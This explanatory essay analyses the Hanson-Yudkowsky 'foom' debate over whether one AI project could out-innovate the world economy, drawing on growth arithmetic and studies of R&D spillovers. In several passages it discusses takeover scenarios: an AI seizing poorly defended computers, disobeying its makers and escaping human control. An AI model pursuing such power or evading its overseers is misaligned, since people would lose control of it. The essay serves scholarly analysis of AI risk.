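# The argument that no single AI project can out-innovate the rest of the world economy

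## The debate and the ideas it rests on

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2008 that no single artificial-intelligence project could out-innovate the rest of the world. New technology comes from a vast number of contributors, he says, and one team working in private can supply only a tiny share of it. His chief opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the risks of very capable AI. Yudkowsky holds that an AI able to redesign itself could go from unremarkable to dominant before anyone else had time to respond. The debaters call this "foom". In this debate, a *project* is one organisation developing AI, together with the AI systems it runs internally. *The rest of the world* is everyone outside the project whose work improves technology, including rival AI developers.

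If one project can pull away from everyone else, that project, or its AI, decides what happens next, and any work on giving the AI acceptable goals has to come first. Otherwise, rivals, customers and governments keep some influence over the outcome. Hanson did not deny that the first possibility deserved study, but he thought people gave it far too much weight.

The debate began on a blog that Hanson and Yudkowsky then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, along with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. The posts begin with a brief exchange in June 2008 and are most frequent from mid-November to mid-December.

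### UberTool

Hanson opened the debate on 12 November 2008 with a story about a company. In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another when people use the first to improve the second. Aiding can run in a circle, where A aids B, B aids C, C aids D, and D aids A. If the circle is short and the aid is strong, the whole set of tools can improve quickly together, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. These storms usually die out, and by his count no more than three in human history have lasted long enough and reached far enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

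Hanson imagined a venture capitalist who receives a business plan from a firm called UberTool. The firm has identified a promising set of tools that can be used to improve one another, and it plans to spend millions improving them rapidly. It may sell a few minor patents along the way, but it will otherwise keep its improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, so that they can make still better tools. Once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, it plans to enter them suddenly and more or less take over the world. The prize is so large that even a tiny probability of success might justify the investment. Hanson asked what it would take to convince the investor that the probability was even that high.

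Yudkowsky answered that the firm would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, though he thought farming was too low a standard. He would also distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flow, since people who believed in such a plan would not behave that way. Hanson then offered a real candidate, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build tools for building better tools and displaced nobody. He went on to ask the question the UberTool story was meant to raise: if that plan is unreasonable, why is it reasonable to expect the same of a small team of AI minds?

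Yudkowsky therefore had to name a difference between a self-improving AI and a self-improving toolshop. He pointed to how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. He said this speed was most of the reason human brains took over and Engelbart did not.

### Yudkowsky's thesis, in two versions

Yudkowsky readily acknowledged that the idea came from an older source, the mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that a machine smarter than its designers would also be better than them at designing machines, so it could build a smarter machine, which could build one smarter still. *Recursive self-improvement* is the general term for this kind of loop, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more.

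In a post titled "AI Go Foom", Hanson wrote out an argument on Yudkowsky's behalf so that he could attack it. In this argument, a machine intelligence can rewrite all of its own code and redesign its own hardware, while people can mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. The machine is therefore better able to improve itself, other things equal. A mind with no fixed limit on its capacity can keep improving indefinitely if it concentrates on doing so, slowly while it is dumb and faster as it gets smarter. Its growth rate must therefore exceed that of a human brain, and a system that grows faster eventually wins, whatever its initial handicap. If the difference in growth rates is large enough, a single computer might go in a few days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

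The arithmetic in the last step is sound. Suppose a project starts at a billionth of the world's capacity and doubles every day, while the world doubles every fifteen years. Thirty doublings multiply the project's capacity by about 1.07 billion, so it catches up in a month. Starting a thousand times smaller would add only ten days. But the conclusion depends on the assumption that the project can grow much faster than the world and sustain that rate, and comparing a machine with one human brain does not establish that.

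Yudkowsky replied that his argument worked differently. He looked at the history of what he called optimisation, meaning any process, such as natural selection or engineering, that finds rare good designs among a great many bad ones. He proposed fitting a curve to the effort that went into the search, the efficiency of the search, and what it produced. He argued that applying the same curve to an AI that uses a large part of its ideas to improve its own efficiency gives a flat result below some threshold and foom above it.

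He illustrated the feedback with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed *c*, the distance covered grows linearly, *x* = *ct*. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, then d*x*/d*t* = *cx*, and the distance grows exponentially, *x* = *x*₀e^(*ct*). In his view, evolution has so far improved human brains and human brains have advanced science, but science has hardly changed human brains. An AI that understood its own design would be able to apply its discoveries to itself.

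The correction concedes that self-improvement does not always run away. It also makes the thesis harder to test, since a long record of modest feedback is what one would see below the threshold. Yudkowsky had in mind Eurisko, an early program that modified its own rules and then stalled, and he later explained the threshold by comparison with a pile of uranium. Hanson replied that the story now rested on a distinction between ordinary innovations and those that improve the process of innovation itself. Growth economists already paid close attention to which changes raise growth rates, and he wanted to see how the new distinction compared with theirs.

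Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how extreme Yudkowsky's claim was. In December Hanson described it as growth of over twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week. Yudkowsky said that this did not sound right. He pictured some years of work to reach the critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI acquired molecular nanotechnology, and more growth after that. He wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years.

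### Local and global

Both men expected rapid change, and Hanson expected change that almost any other economist would call explosive. He extrapolated from earlier jumps in growth (animal brains, humans, farming, industry) and forecast a new mode in which the economy would double every week to month. In a later restatement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he predicted that the world economy would go through a transition of about a decade, some time in the next few centuries, and then double every few months or faster.

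Hanson rejected the idea of a *local takeoff*, in which one project pulls far ahead of all others combined. Foom in the strict sense is a local takeoff over weeks or less. Hanson instead expected a *global takeoff*, in which many parties speed up together. Yudkowsky described this alternative as he understood Hanson's view, warning that he might be attacking a straw man. In his description, a large population of specialised AIs trades knowledge and skills, and together with their owners and the surrounding economy they improve at a compounding rate that no single member could reach.

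Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10%. Neither derived his figure from a model, so the numbers show little more than how much the two men disagreed.

At a live debate in 2011, an audience member asked whether a local outcome would be more likely if AI went more quickly from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability. Hanson agreed that it would, if all other speeds stayed the same. But he argued that a project's speed matters relative to everyone else's, and that a year is a long time in a world economy that doubles every month. He gave the example of software copies of human brains that run twenty times faster than the originals. If no team can run them more cheaply than the others, the whole economy speeds up and no team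 gets ahead.

### From Jane Street to *Superintelligence*

The 2011 debate took place on 29 June at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had of theirs. Yudkowsky defended it against Hanson with a scenario he had borrowed from someone else, "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team combines published ideas with a few deep insights of its own and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. The audience favoured Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 afterwards, when many more people were undecided than before. Writing about his "win", Hanson noted that contrarians usually win such votes.

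Hanson also said he now thought the question depended on how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. This property is called *lumpiness*, the degree to which progress comes in a few large innovations instead of many small ones. He granted that a runaway would follow if one insight could make an AI better at finding the next than all the research teams who share their results, but he thought such insights were very rare.

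MIRI published the posts and the transcript as a free e-book in 2013. That year, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib that he sided with Hanson, assuming superintelligence arrived at all, and was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence so plausible.

A year later the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed the book as an account of AI's future and the risks it may pose to civilisation. Hanson responded with a post on the blog Overcoming Bias called "I Still Don't Get Foom". Bostrom had described a system, built by a single project, that passes the level of one ordinary adult, then a crossover point beyond which its own actions drive most of its further improvement, and eventually the combined intellectual capability of present-day humanity. He thought this climb was more likely to take between minutes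 and years than decades, and that one project might well end up ruling everything.

Hanson noticed that the lines for the single adult and for humanity stayed flat while the project's line climbed, apparently because the project shared nothing and nobody else's tools improved much. He objected that the rest of the world is already innovating as hard as it can, and that if better software makes it easier to write better software, it should help programmers outside the project nearly as much as those inside it. He asked what gives one small project so great an advantage, and complained that Bostrom had assumed an answer without arguing for one. The post also set aside brain emulation, the route by which Hanson expected machine intelligence to arrive, and dealt only with software. That choice has worked out well for him because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff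 Speeds* points out, machine learning has since advanced much faster than emulation.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, revived some of Hanson's arguments for gradual change, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. In *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) defends the opposing "brain in a basement" scenario, but concedes that the great majority of his fellow safety researchers consider it somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified".

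### Ideas as economic goods

Hanson's question to Bostrom draws on some peculiarities of ideas. Any number of people can use one design for a lathe at the same time, but two people cannot use the same lathe at once. Economists call ideas such as the design *non-rival*, and call lathes, computers, laboratories and researchers' hours *rival*. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2008, writing that more than one actor can use a good design unless patents prevent it, whereas an AI that seized the world's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs off them.

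New ideas come mostly from research effort. The number found in a year is roughly the number of researchers times the number each one finds. Yudkowsky's favourite illustration, which Astral Codex Ten retells, is Moore's law, the trend by which the density of transistors on a chip doubled about every year and a half. That interval reflects how fast human engineers think. If the same engineers thought a million times faster, the next doubling would naively take 47 seconds, though at that pace something other than thinking, such as building the factory, would set the limit. AI can add researchers or make each one more productive. When the ideas it finds are better research tools, those tools help it find more ideas, a loop called recursive self-improvement.

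The debate also rests on *spillover*, the benefit that one party's innovation brings to others who do not pay its full value. Some spillover comes through ordinary trade. Hanson says that in the software business, a team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it, which funds the team's next project and lets buyers build on the result. A firm that hoards its improvements gives up that income. Spillover also comes through imitation and leaks. Hanson argues that the gains from farming and industry spread more evenly than those from earlier transitions because information leaked more easily, helped by shared standards. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky objected that an organisation willing to pay for secrecy can have it, and cited the US National Security Agency. Hanson asked why, if so, firms do not keep more secrets.

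A toy example shows how much leakage matters. Suppose each of a hundred firms finds one equally useful improvement a year. If every improvement leaks, every firm uses all 100. If one firm imitates UberTool, keeping its own improvement secret while still picking up the others', it uses 100 and its rivals use 99. To use twice as many as its rivals, it would have to find 99 a year by itself, as many as all of them together. If only half of the other firms' improvements leak, it would need to find about 51. If none leak, it would need only two.

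## What the claim says and what would count against it

Hanson wrote "I Still Don't Get Foom", his 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, as an essay and not as a proof. As a list of premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. Progress is the sum of very many small improvements, and very many people and firms contribute them.
2. One project contributes only a tiny share.
3. Feedback that speeds up the project, such as better software making it easier to write software, speeds up the rest of the world nearly as much.
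4. A project that closes itself off to keep its gains gives up revenue and outside improvements that it needs for its own growth.

Hanson concludes that the project cannot overtake the world. He connects this to his premises with the conditional "if a project can't innovate faster than the world, it can't grow faster".

Premise 1 comes from Hanson's definition of intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. He thinks brains and computers do those tasks by combining many specialised modules. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. A much better system needs much better versions of most of them, so improving any one module is not enough. He compared people who hope to invent superintelligence in one project to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, and who pictures a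 blacksmith forging an industry.

For premise 2, Hanson took his idea of a project's size from Bostrom, who had compared the delays between rival AI projects to the delays between nations in developing nuclear weapons and rockets. Hanson thought that projects of that size could not produce better versions of thousands of modules.

But a small share is not a barrier by itself if the project keeps growing faster than the rest of the world, so the argument depends most on premise 3. If feedback reaches everyone about equally, the project and the world speed up together and the project's share hardly changes. Premise 4 addresses the obvious way around this, that the project could keep its improvements to itself.

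Premise 4 combines two separate losses, one of revenue and one of outside improvements. Hanson explains the loss of revenue, though a project with patient investors might do without sales for quite a while. The loss of outside improvements does not follow from secrecy alone, since a secretive firm can still buy everybody else's software, as UberTool would have done. It would follow if the project's designs diverged so far from common ones that outside modules no longer fitted. Hanson says in the same post that software is fragile and depends on its context, which makes this plausible, but he does not connect that point to the loss of outside improvements.

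The conditional also has a gap, because a project can grow without innovating, either by stealing or by reinvesting more of its income than others do. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), Hanson puts the doubling time of a fully automated factory at a few months with today's technology. An owner who put all the output of such factories into more factories would outgrow the world without inventing anything. But other owners could do the same, so this gives no single project an advantage.

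### How Hanson's wording changed

Since 2008, Hanson has attacked much the same scenario, in which a team with tiny resources becomes stronger than everyone else combined. The time this takes has varied in his descriptions. In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement takes over the world in a weekend. In 2014 the takeover took weeks. *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about an economy of emulated brains, gave "days to months", and *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017) gave "hours to months". These changes matter less than what he added to the argument, because he was describing other people's scenario each time.

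*The Age of Em* adds theft to the claim, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in full in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. The project now wins if it becomes better than the rest of the world at some combination of innovating and stealing. This fills part of the gap in the 2014 conditional, but it makes the claim harder to defend, because none of the four premises is about theft. A small group might be very good at breaking into other people's computers even if it makes a tiny share of the world's inventions.

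The same passage lists fifteen reasons for doubting the scenario, among them that most economic progress does not come from basic research and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. Hanson gives each about a line. One reader complained under Muehlhauser's post that the works Hanson cites do not support such strong assertions. Muehlhauser, who had introduced Hanson as one of the best-informed critics of the scenario, replied that he definitely agreed with the reader.

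In 2017 Hanson added another way for the scenario to come true. The system might reach a level of ability at which a natural threshold or an economy of scale makes larger systems far more capable than their relative size would suggest. This concession is important because Premise 1 is a reason to doubt that a team will find a few enormous insights, but it doesn't count against a case where the insights are ordinary and the advantage comes from size.

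Hanson restated his position in 2024, in a debate with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. He described innovation as invention plus diffusion, meaning the spread of an invention to the people who use it, and said that diffusion typically matters more. He also argued, much more generally, that small parts of the world find it hard to grow much faster than the world does, and mostly grow by trading with the rest of it. He granted that some places have grown faster for a time. His 2014 argument was that a lone project would have difficulty finding enough improvements, and the 2024 version adds the difficulty of getting them into use, which requires other people.

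Shapira replied that if diffusion is the slow part, an AI with more computing power than all of humanity has an enormous advantage, because one part of it can pass an idea to another in under a millisecond. That seems right for improvements to the AI itself, but less convincing for the rest of the economy, where diffusion means that factories and hospitals change how they work. He also replied that the world does not all grow together. Apes have not shared in human growth, and horses stopped sharing in it when people no longer needed them for transport. On his account, a system grows together with its inputs, and people grow together because they are useful to one another. Hanson's generalisation would then hold only while the project still needs the rest of the world, which is the point in dispute.

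### What "out-innovate" could mean

A project could out-innovate the world by improving at a faster rate or by producing a larger total. The first is common, as Hanson acknowledges, since small things often outgrow large ones for a while. He denies that one project could produce more innovation than everyone else combined. In the Jane Street debate he defended a stronger claim, because the motion compared the first movers' share only with the shares that first movers in farming and industry had won. A project could win a far larger share than Britain got from industry and still be smaller than the rest of the world combined. The four premises count more strongly against an outright takeover than against a project winning such a share.

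It also matters whether the contest is over AI or over all technology. In *The Age of Em*, innovating means making the AI better at a wide range of mental tasks with fixed resources. Hanson thinks general ability consists of thousands of separate abilities, so for him beating the world at AI is nearly the same as beating it at everything. Someone who thinks AI progress depends on a fairly narrow set of methods will separate the two. On that view, the project has to beat only the people working on those methods, who are far fewer than the world's innovators. Whether this would let it outgrow the economy is a separate question. Yudkowsky's claim covers both AI and technology in general. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition, in which the AI becomes far smarter than anything else around and can deliver, in a short time, technology that would take humans decades.

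Under the same definition, "fast" means weeks or hours rather than years or decades, although Yudkowsky had said in 2008 that his argument would survive a foom of two years. Hanson argues against the short version, where his case is strongest. Over several years a leading project has more time to grow, though its rivals also have more time to copy it. Shapira said his fears do not depend on the speed, and that even decades would be fast enough if humans could neither control the AI nor keep up with it.

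Hanson has never called the scenario impossible. In his 2014 post he calls the degree of unevenness it requires "implausibly extreme". In *AI Risk, Again* he accepts that it is logically possible and that nothing we know rules it out, but finds it very far from past experience. A coherent story in which one project wins therefore does not refute him, but evidence that the story is likely would.

Hanson's 2008 estimate of less than 1% was for a sudden local takeoff. His 2024 estimate was also less than 1%, but for AI doom. He reached it by multiplying the probabilities of seven assumptions: the system improves itself by many orders of magnitude, people fail to stop it, its abilities are broad, it has goals and acts on them, it does not obey its makers, its values have changed from theirs, and no other AI notices and opposes it. If each is 50% likely and independent of the others, the product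 is about 0.8%. Shapira objected that almost any prediction looks unlikely when split up like this, and that the assumptions are not independent. If, for example, the first has a 50% chance and each of the others has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the product is about 27%. Several of the seven also concern the AI's goals and whether it obeys its makers, so someone could accept Hanson's figure for doom and still think it quite likely that one project will out-innovate everyone else.

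In 2017 Hanson listed beliefs that look like counter-evidence but are not enough to imply a local takeoff: that machines will one day be much smarter than people, that this will happen soon, and that a world full of smart machines will grow much faster than ours does. He holds the first and the last himself. Expecting a local takeoff also requires believing that a team that starts out small could quickly become better at improving its own abilities than everybody else, including similar teams.

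The two sides also disagree about what an observer would see beforehand. Hanson told Shapira that he would watch for jumps in the rate at which AI automates jobs and in the revenue of the firms that supply the automation. He also said that past accelerations were visible while they happened. In an earlier exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky had said that he mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies. Ordinary growth figures are therefore at most weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

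### How long it takes to reach parity

The formula for the time a project needs to catch up is simple. Let *a* be the project's starting share of the world's capacity, *g* its continuous growth rate and *w* the growth rate of everyone else. After time *t* the project has *a*e^(*gt*) and the others have (1 − *a*)e^(*wt*). These are equal when

*t* = ln((1 − *a*)/*a*) / (*g* − *w*).

Suppose a project starts with 1/10,000 of the world's capacity and doubles every year (*g* = 0.693), while the rest of the world grows 3% a year (*w* = 0.030). The numerator is 9.21 and the denominator 0.664, so the project reaches parity in about 14 years. To reach parity in four weeks, it would have to double about every two days.

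| Starting share | Project doubles every | Rest of the world | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | year | grows 3% a year | 3.3 years |
| 1/10,000 | year | grows 3% a year | 14 years |
| 1/1,000,000 | year | grows 3% a year | 21 years |
| 1/10,000 | 2.1 days | grows 3% a year | 4 weeks |
| 1/10,000 | month | doubles every two months | 27 months |
| 1/10,000 | month | grows at 95% of the project's rate | 22 years |
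| 1/10,000 | month | doubles every month | never |

The project's starting share matters little, because the time it needs to catch up depends on the logarithm of that share. If the project that doubles every year started a hundred times smaller, it would need only seven more years. This weakens premise 2, which leaves out how fast the project grows.

The gap between the two growth rates matters far more, and the 95% row fairly represents premise 3. If feedback helps outsiders nearly as much as insiders, a project that doubles every month still needs 22 years. By then the rest of the world would have grown by a factor of about 10^76, so both would have hit physical limits long before. Hanson can therefore concede that the project has a small advantage.

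The project starts adding more capacity each year than everyone else combined well before it matches their total capacity. In the 14-year case, this happens after about nine years, when the project is still about 4% as large as they are. If "out-innovate" means making more progress per year, the project has already done so by then.

A project could reach Bostrom's "civilization baseline", the combined capability of present-day humanity, without out-innovating the rest of the world, as the last row of the table shows. A project that starts with a ten-thousandth of the world's capacity and doubles every month passes the baseline in a little over 13 months. If everyone else also doubles every month, the project still has only a ten-thousandth of the world's capacity at that point, though it would be astonishingly capable by present standards and perhaps dangerous.

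All of this assumes constant growth rates, which have to be estimated separately. The formula only shows how large an advantage the project needs and how long it must last.

### OpenAI's revenue as a test

OpenAI has grown far faster than the world economy from a base of billions of dollars. The forum post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) estimates that its revenue grew by 200–300% in 2025, and calls growth above 100% at that size close to unprecedented. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) gives annualised revenue of $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion a year later. If world output is about $110 trillion a year, $20 billion is roughly one part in 5,500. A firm that tripled its revenue every year from there would match the output of the rest of the world in about eight years.

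Nobody should expect that. The same forum post reports that Anthropic, a rival AI developer, tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026. Projecting that rate over the rest of the year would give about $800 billion, but the post calls doing so stupid. Even so, a small part of the world has grown much faster than the whole for several years in a row, which Hanson says is hard to do.

But OpenAI's income is a poor measure of its innovation. If a law firm cancels a database subscription and pays OpenAI instead, OpenAI's share of world income rises, but the world gains no new technology. OpenAI's revenue also includes the value of everything it buys to provide its service, most obviously computing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, quotes figures for US spending on computing of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Other companies design and make the chips, and improve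 them with each generation. OpenAI also draws on research published by outsiders, and its income comes from customers who found uses for the product. It grew by selling access, whereas the project in the foom scenario keeps its gains to itself.

Revenue does not measure a project's *inside share*, the fraction of the technical progress it uses that it produces itself. Suppose a firm makes 1% of the progress it uses and takes the other 99% from outside. If it triples its customers, its income triples, but its inside share is still 1%. If outside progress then stopped, the firm would lose nearly all its improvement despite its higher income. With an inside share above one half, the firm would produce more of the progress it uses than everyone else supplies to it. Income can help raise the inside share by paying for researchers and computers, but a revenue figure does not show by how much.

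The revenue does bear on another of Hanson's views. In 2024 he thought it was not at all crazy that people might still do some jobs better than AI in 2100, and he named the income of automation suppliers as part of his warning sign. That income has since risen steeply. But it has risen at several competing firms at once, and Anthropic's has grown faster than OpenAI's. This is closer to the global takeoff Hanson expects than to one project leaving the others behind.

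## Why innovation is thought to need many contributors

Hanson relied mostly on examples to support premise 1, that progress is the sum of very many small improvements by very many people. Economists have also measured something close to this pattern in firms and countries.

### Engelbart, New York and the blacksmith

Hanson chose Douglas Engelbart because Engelbart had nearly everything a self-improving toolshop would seem to need. He published his plan for better tools in 1962, then led a skilled team that worked on it for years. In 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first computer mouse, along with video conferencing, email and hypertext, the linked documents later used on the web. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed.

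In the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, Hanson notes that Engelbart's tools do not seem to have made his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He doubts that the team was held back by a missing idea, and thinks that even travelling forward in time to see modern software would have made little difference to Engelbart. Most tools, he says, also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of people who build and use them.

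One team running out of money is weak evidence for Hanson's account, though what happened next fits it. Several of Engelbart's colleagues moved to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and many firms turned the ideas into products over the following decades. The case is weaker as a guide to AI, because Engelbart's tools helped a fixed number of people write and organise their work, and people still had to do the inventing.

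In 2010 Hanson made the same point using New York. He cited an estimate that the land in and around the city was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, and he put this at over 30% of the value of all land in developed countries. His figures give about 27%, since real estate in those countries was worth $62 trillion and land makes up about a third of real estate value. New York's land is worth so much because people want to be near the other people there. Yet New Yorkers settled most of the city's layout in the days of horses and typewriters, and nobody fully understands why it works so well.

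Hanson imagined some very clever people who discover a deep theory of cities and use it to design a far better one. Everyone pays to move in, and the designers spend the money on better theories, better designs and finally a war machine. Nobody worries about this, he says, because making a good city is mostly a matter of getting many details right. Someone who builds from scratch avoids the cost of altering an old city, but has to know in advance which changes are good. He thinks the same is true of minds, because their parts depend on one another in ways that nobody understands well enough to redesign a whole mind at once.

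The comparison is less convincing for software that developers can test quickly and inexpensively. A programmer can build a thousand versions of a small program and keep the one that works best, which a planner cannot do with New York. Hanson's objection still holds where nobody has a good test of what "better" means, or where each test takes a lot of time or money.

His medieval blacksmith example suggests that using innovations also takes many people. Industry is spread across thousands of places and takes thousands of people to run, so the blacksmith could not have run it himself even if someone had given him all the designs. But a few European countries industrialised early and used the advantage to dominate much of the world. A project that stays the size of a workshop resembles the blacksmith, but one that grew to have a country's resources would fit Yudkowsky's view better.

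### No single place to improve a mind

Hanson's view of intelligence leads him to expect the same of minds. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and Hanson argues that this pattern would appear even if no single ingredient made some people better across tasks. Suppose a mind has 1,000 modules whose quality varies independently from person to person, and each task uses a random 500 of them. Any two tasks then share about 250 modules, and people's scores on the two tasks will have a correlation of about 0.5.

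If minds consist of many modules and each task uses 500 of them, doubling the quality of one module raises their average quality by only 0.2%, and does nothing for tasks that don't use it. An inventor would gain much more by finding and improving a module that nearly every task uses, and the obvious candidate is the ability to learn. Hanson replies that learning is itself a collection of skills, so a project would have to become much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

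He also drew on his nine years of work in AI, which ended in about 1994. In that time he had never seen a choice of architecture (a system's overall design, as distinct from the knowledge it holds) make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He thought most advances in software came when hardware became cheap enough to run ideas that people already had.

### What firms learn from one another

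Another firm's research can help a firm by giving it ideas, or hurt it by taking its customers. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated the two effects by measuring how closely US firms matched in the fields they patented in and in the products they sold. Research by a firm that patents in the same fields but sells different products should be almost entirely helpful. They found that the help outweighed the harm, and that the return to society from research and development (R&D) was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it.

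Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and 1,985 firms instead of 705. For each firm, they added up the accumulated R&D of all the others, giving more weight to firms with more similar patents. If this outside pool was 1% larger, the firm's sales were about 0.23% higher for the same labour, capital and R&D of its own. If its own accumulated R&D was 1% larger, its sales were only about 0.015% higher.

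From these figures they estimated that an extra dollar of accumulated R&D adds about 58 cents a year to the combined output of all firms, and about 14 cents to the output of the firm that spends it. By their formula, roughly three-quarters of the 14 cents comes from business taken from rivals.

The same figures give a rough estimate of a typical firm's inside share. If every firm's accumulated research grew at the same rate, about 6% of a firm's productivity growth from research, or 0.015/(0.015 + 0.231), would come from its own research and the other 94% from other firms' research.

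A boom in a field could raise both research and sales, which could look like a spillover from one firm's research to other firms. Lucking and colleagues checked for this using changes in state and federal tax credits, which make R&D cheaper for reasons unrelated to a boom. The estimated effect on productivity remained, though a similar estimate based on firms' stock-market value fell by about two-thirds. They also found that spillovers were about as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, so the growth of the software industry had not obviously helped firms keep their ideas to themselves.

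This supports Hanson's view that an ordinary firm owes much to others. But the calculation of returns assumes that all firms are alike in size and in their links to one another. Bloom and colleagues found that research by smaller firms benefits others less, because those firms tend to work in niches. The estimates also come from a world in which hundreds of firms do research at once, so they do not show what would happen if one firm had most of the researchers.

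### What countries get from abroad

Countries depend on outsiders even more heavily. *International Technology Diffusion* (Keller 2004) reports that foreign technology accounts for 90% or more of productivity growth in most countries. This is mainly because most countries do little research. In 1995 the seven largest industrial economies did about 84% of the world's R&D while producing 64% of its output.

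An AI project trying to lead the world would be more like one of those seven than like a typical country, so the 90% figure probably overstates how much the project would depend on others. The figure also shows that countries benefit more from their own research than from the same amount of research done elsewhere. If a country does 1% of the world's research and gets 10% of its productivity growth from it, each unit of its own research contributes about eleven times as much to that growth as a unit done elsewhere.

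Distance and the cost of learning explain some of this. In *Geographic Localization of International Technology Diffusion*, Keller (2000) found that a country 10% further from a major source of technology such as the United States had productivity about 0.15% lower on average. The effect of distance was shrinking, and foreign R&D was becoming more important relative to domestic R&D. Some knowledge is hard to transfer even when its owner wants to share it. Keller cites estimates by the economist David Teece that transferring technology from a parent company to its foreign subsidiary accounted for almost 20% of a project's total cost. Engineers can write down only part of what they know and have to teach the rest in person.

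The economists Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum built a model of this process, which Keller sets out. Researchers in each country find ideas, and each idea reaches other countries after a random delay. Producers in each country use the best ideas that have arrived so far. If the average delay is 1/ε years and the flow of new ideas grows at a continuous rate *g*, then foreign research counts for

ε / (ε + *g*)

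as much as equally productive research at home. The reason is that ideas arriving from abroad today date from a time when researchers were finding fewer of them.

The table applies the formula to a case that Eaton and Kortum did not have in mind, in which a project receives outsiders' ideas after a delay while research inside and outside the project grows at the same rate.

| Average delay | Flow of ideas grows 4% a year | Doubles every year | Doubles every month |
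|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 1 year | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| 1 month | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

At historical rates of growth, outside research keeps most of its value even if it arrives ten years late. If the flow of ideas doubled every month, a one-year delay would reduce the value of outside research to about a tenth. A project would then have much less reason to depend on outsiders, even if they did as much research as ever. This assumes that ideas would travel no faster when research sped up. If delays shrank in proportion, outside research would keep as much of its value as it does now.

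Keller warns against reading too much into such models, because they rest on assumptions that are hard to test and economists often take some of the values from earlier work instead of estimating them. A simpler method also has problems. In a study of 22 rich countries, David Coe and Elhanan Helpman found that productivity was higher in countries that imported more from partners with a lot of R&D. Keller got equally good results when he replaced the real import shares with random ones. Productivity therefore seems to move with research done abroad, but Coe and Helpman's test does not show how the knowledge spreads.

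### When progress is lumpy

The opposing case is that a few discoveries matter enormously. Hanson himself listed this lumpiness in 2008 among the factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead. Suppose ten teams each design a product whose quality is the number of yes-or-no design choices the team gets right, with an even chance on each choice. With 10,000 choices, the best team will typically be about 1.5% better than the average, and with 100 choices about 15% better. With only four choices, there is nearly an even chance that some team gets all four right and scores twice the average.

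In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the human brain, Yudkowsky's favourite case, after Yudkowsky published an imaginary conversation between two observers of early humans. The first observer thinks that creatures with language will soon design complex machines. The second, who has only seen evolution at work, finds this absurd and asks why chimpanzees would not do it too, since they share about 95% of their genes with the early humans and so should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The first observer suggests several possible reasons, including learning that compounds and a threshold in the nature of thought, but does not know which is right.

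Hanson replied that chimpanzees could not copy the improvements to the human brain. Useful genes do not pass easily between species, so those improvements could spread only as humans spread. People can imitate each other's ideas, however, so he asked what would stop the next big innovation from spreading that way. This is a good reply to the claim that one party will keep its lead, but it does not address how lumpy innovation is. In 2014 Hanson wrote that human mental modules differ only slightly from those of other primates, just enough to let people pass on a lot of culture.

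That concession supports both men's arguments. As Yudkowsky says, a small change in design had a huge effect. But on Hanson's reading, the effect was that very many individuals could build on one another's ideas, and the progress that followed came from them.

Yudkowsky also pointed to single ideas that greatly reduce the effort needed to solve a wide range of problems, which he called *insights*. His example was calculus, which made many problems in physics much easier. Hanson agreed that such ideas exist, but thought that insights probably follow something like a power law, with a great many that apply narrowly and a few that apply widely. On that view, a project could get far ahead by finding a widely applicable insight, but it would have to be lucky, and it would still need many narrow insights to make use of it.

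### Cyc, transformers and scaling

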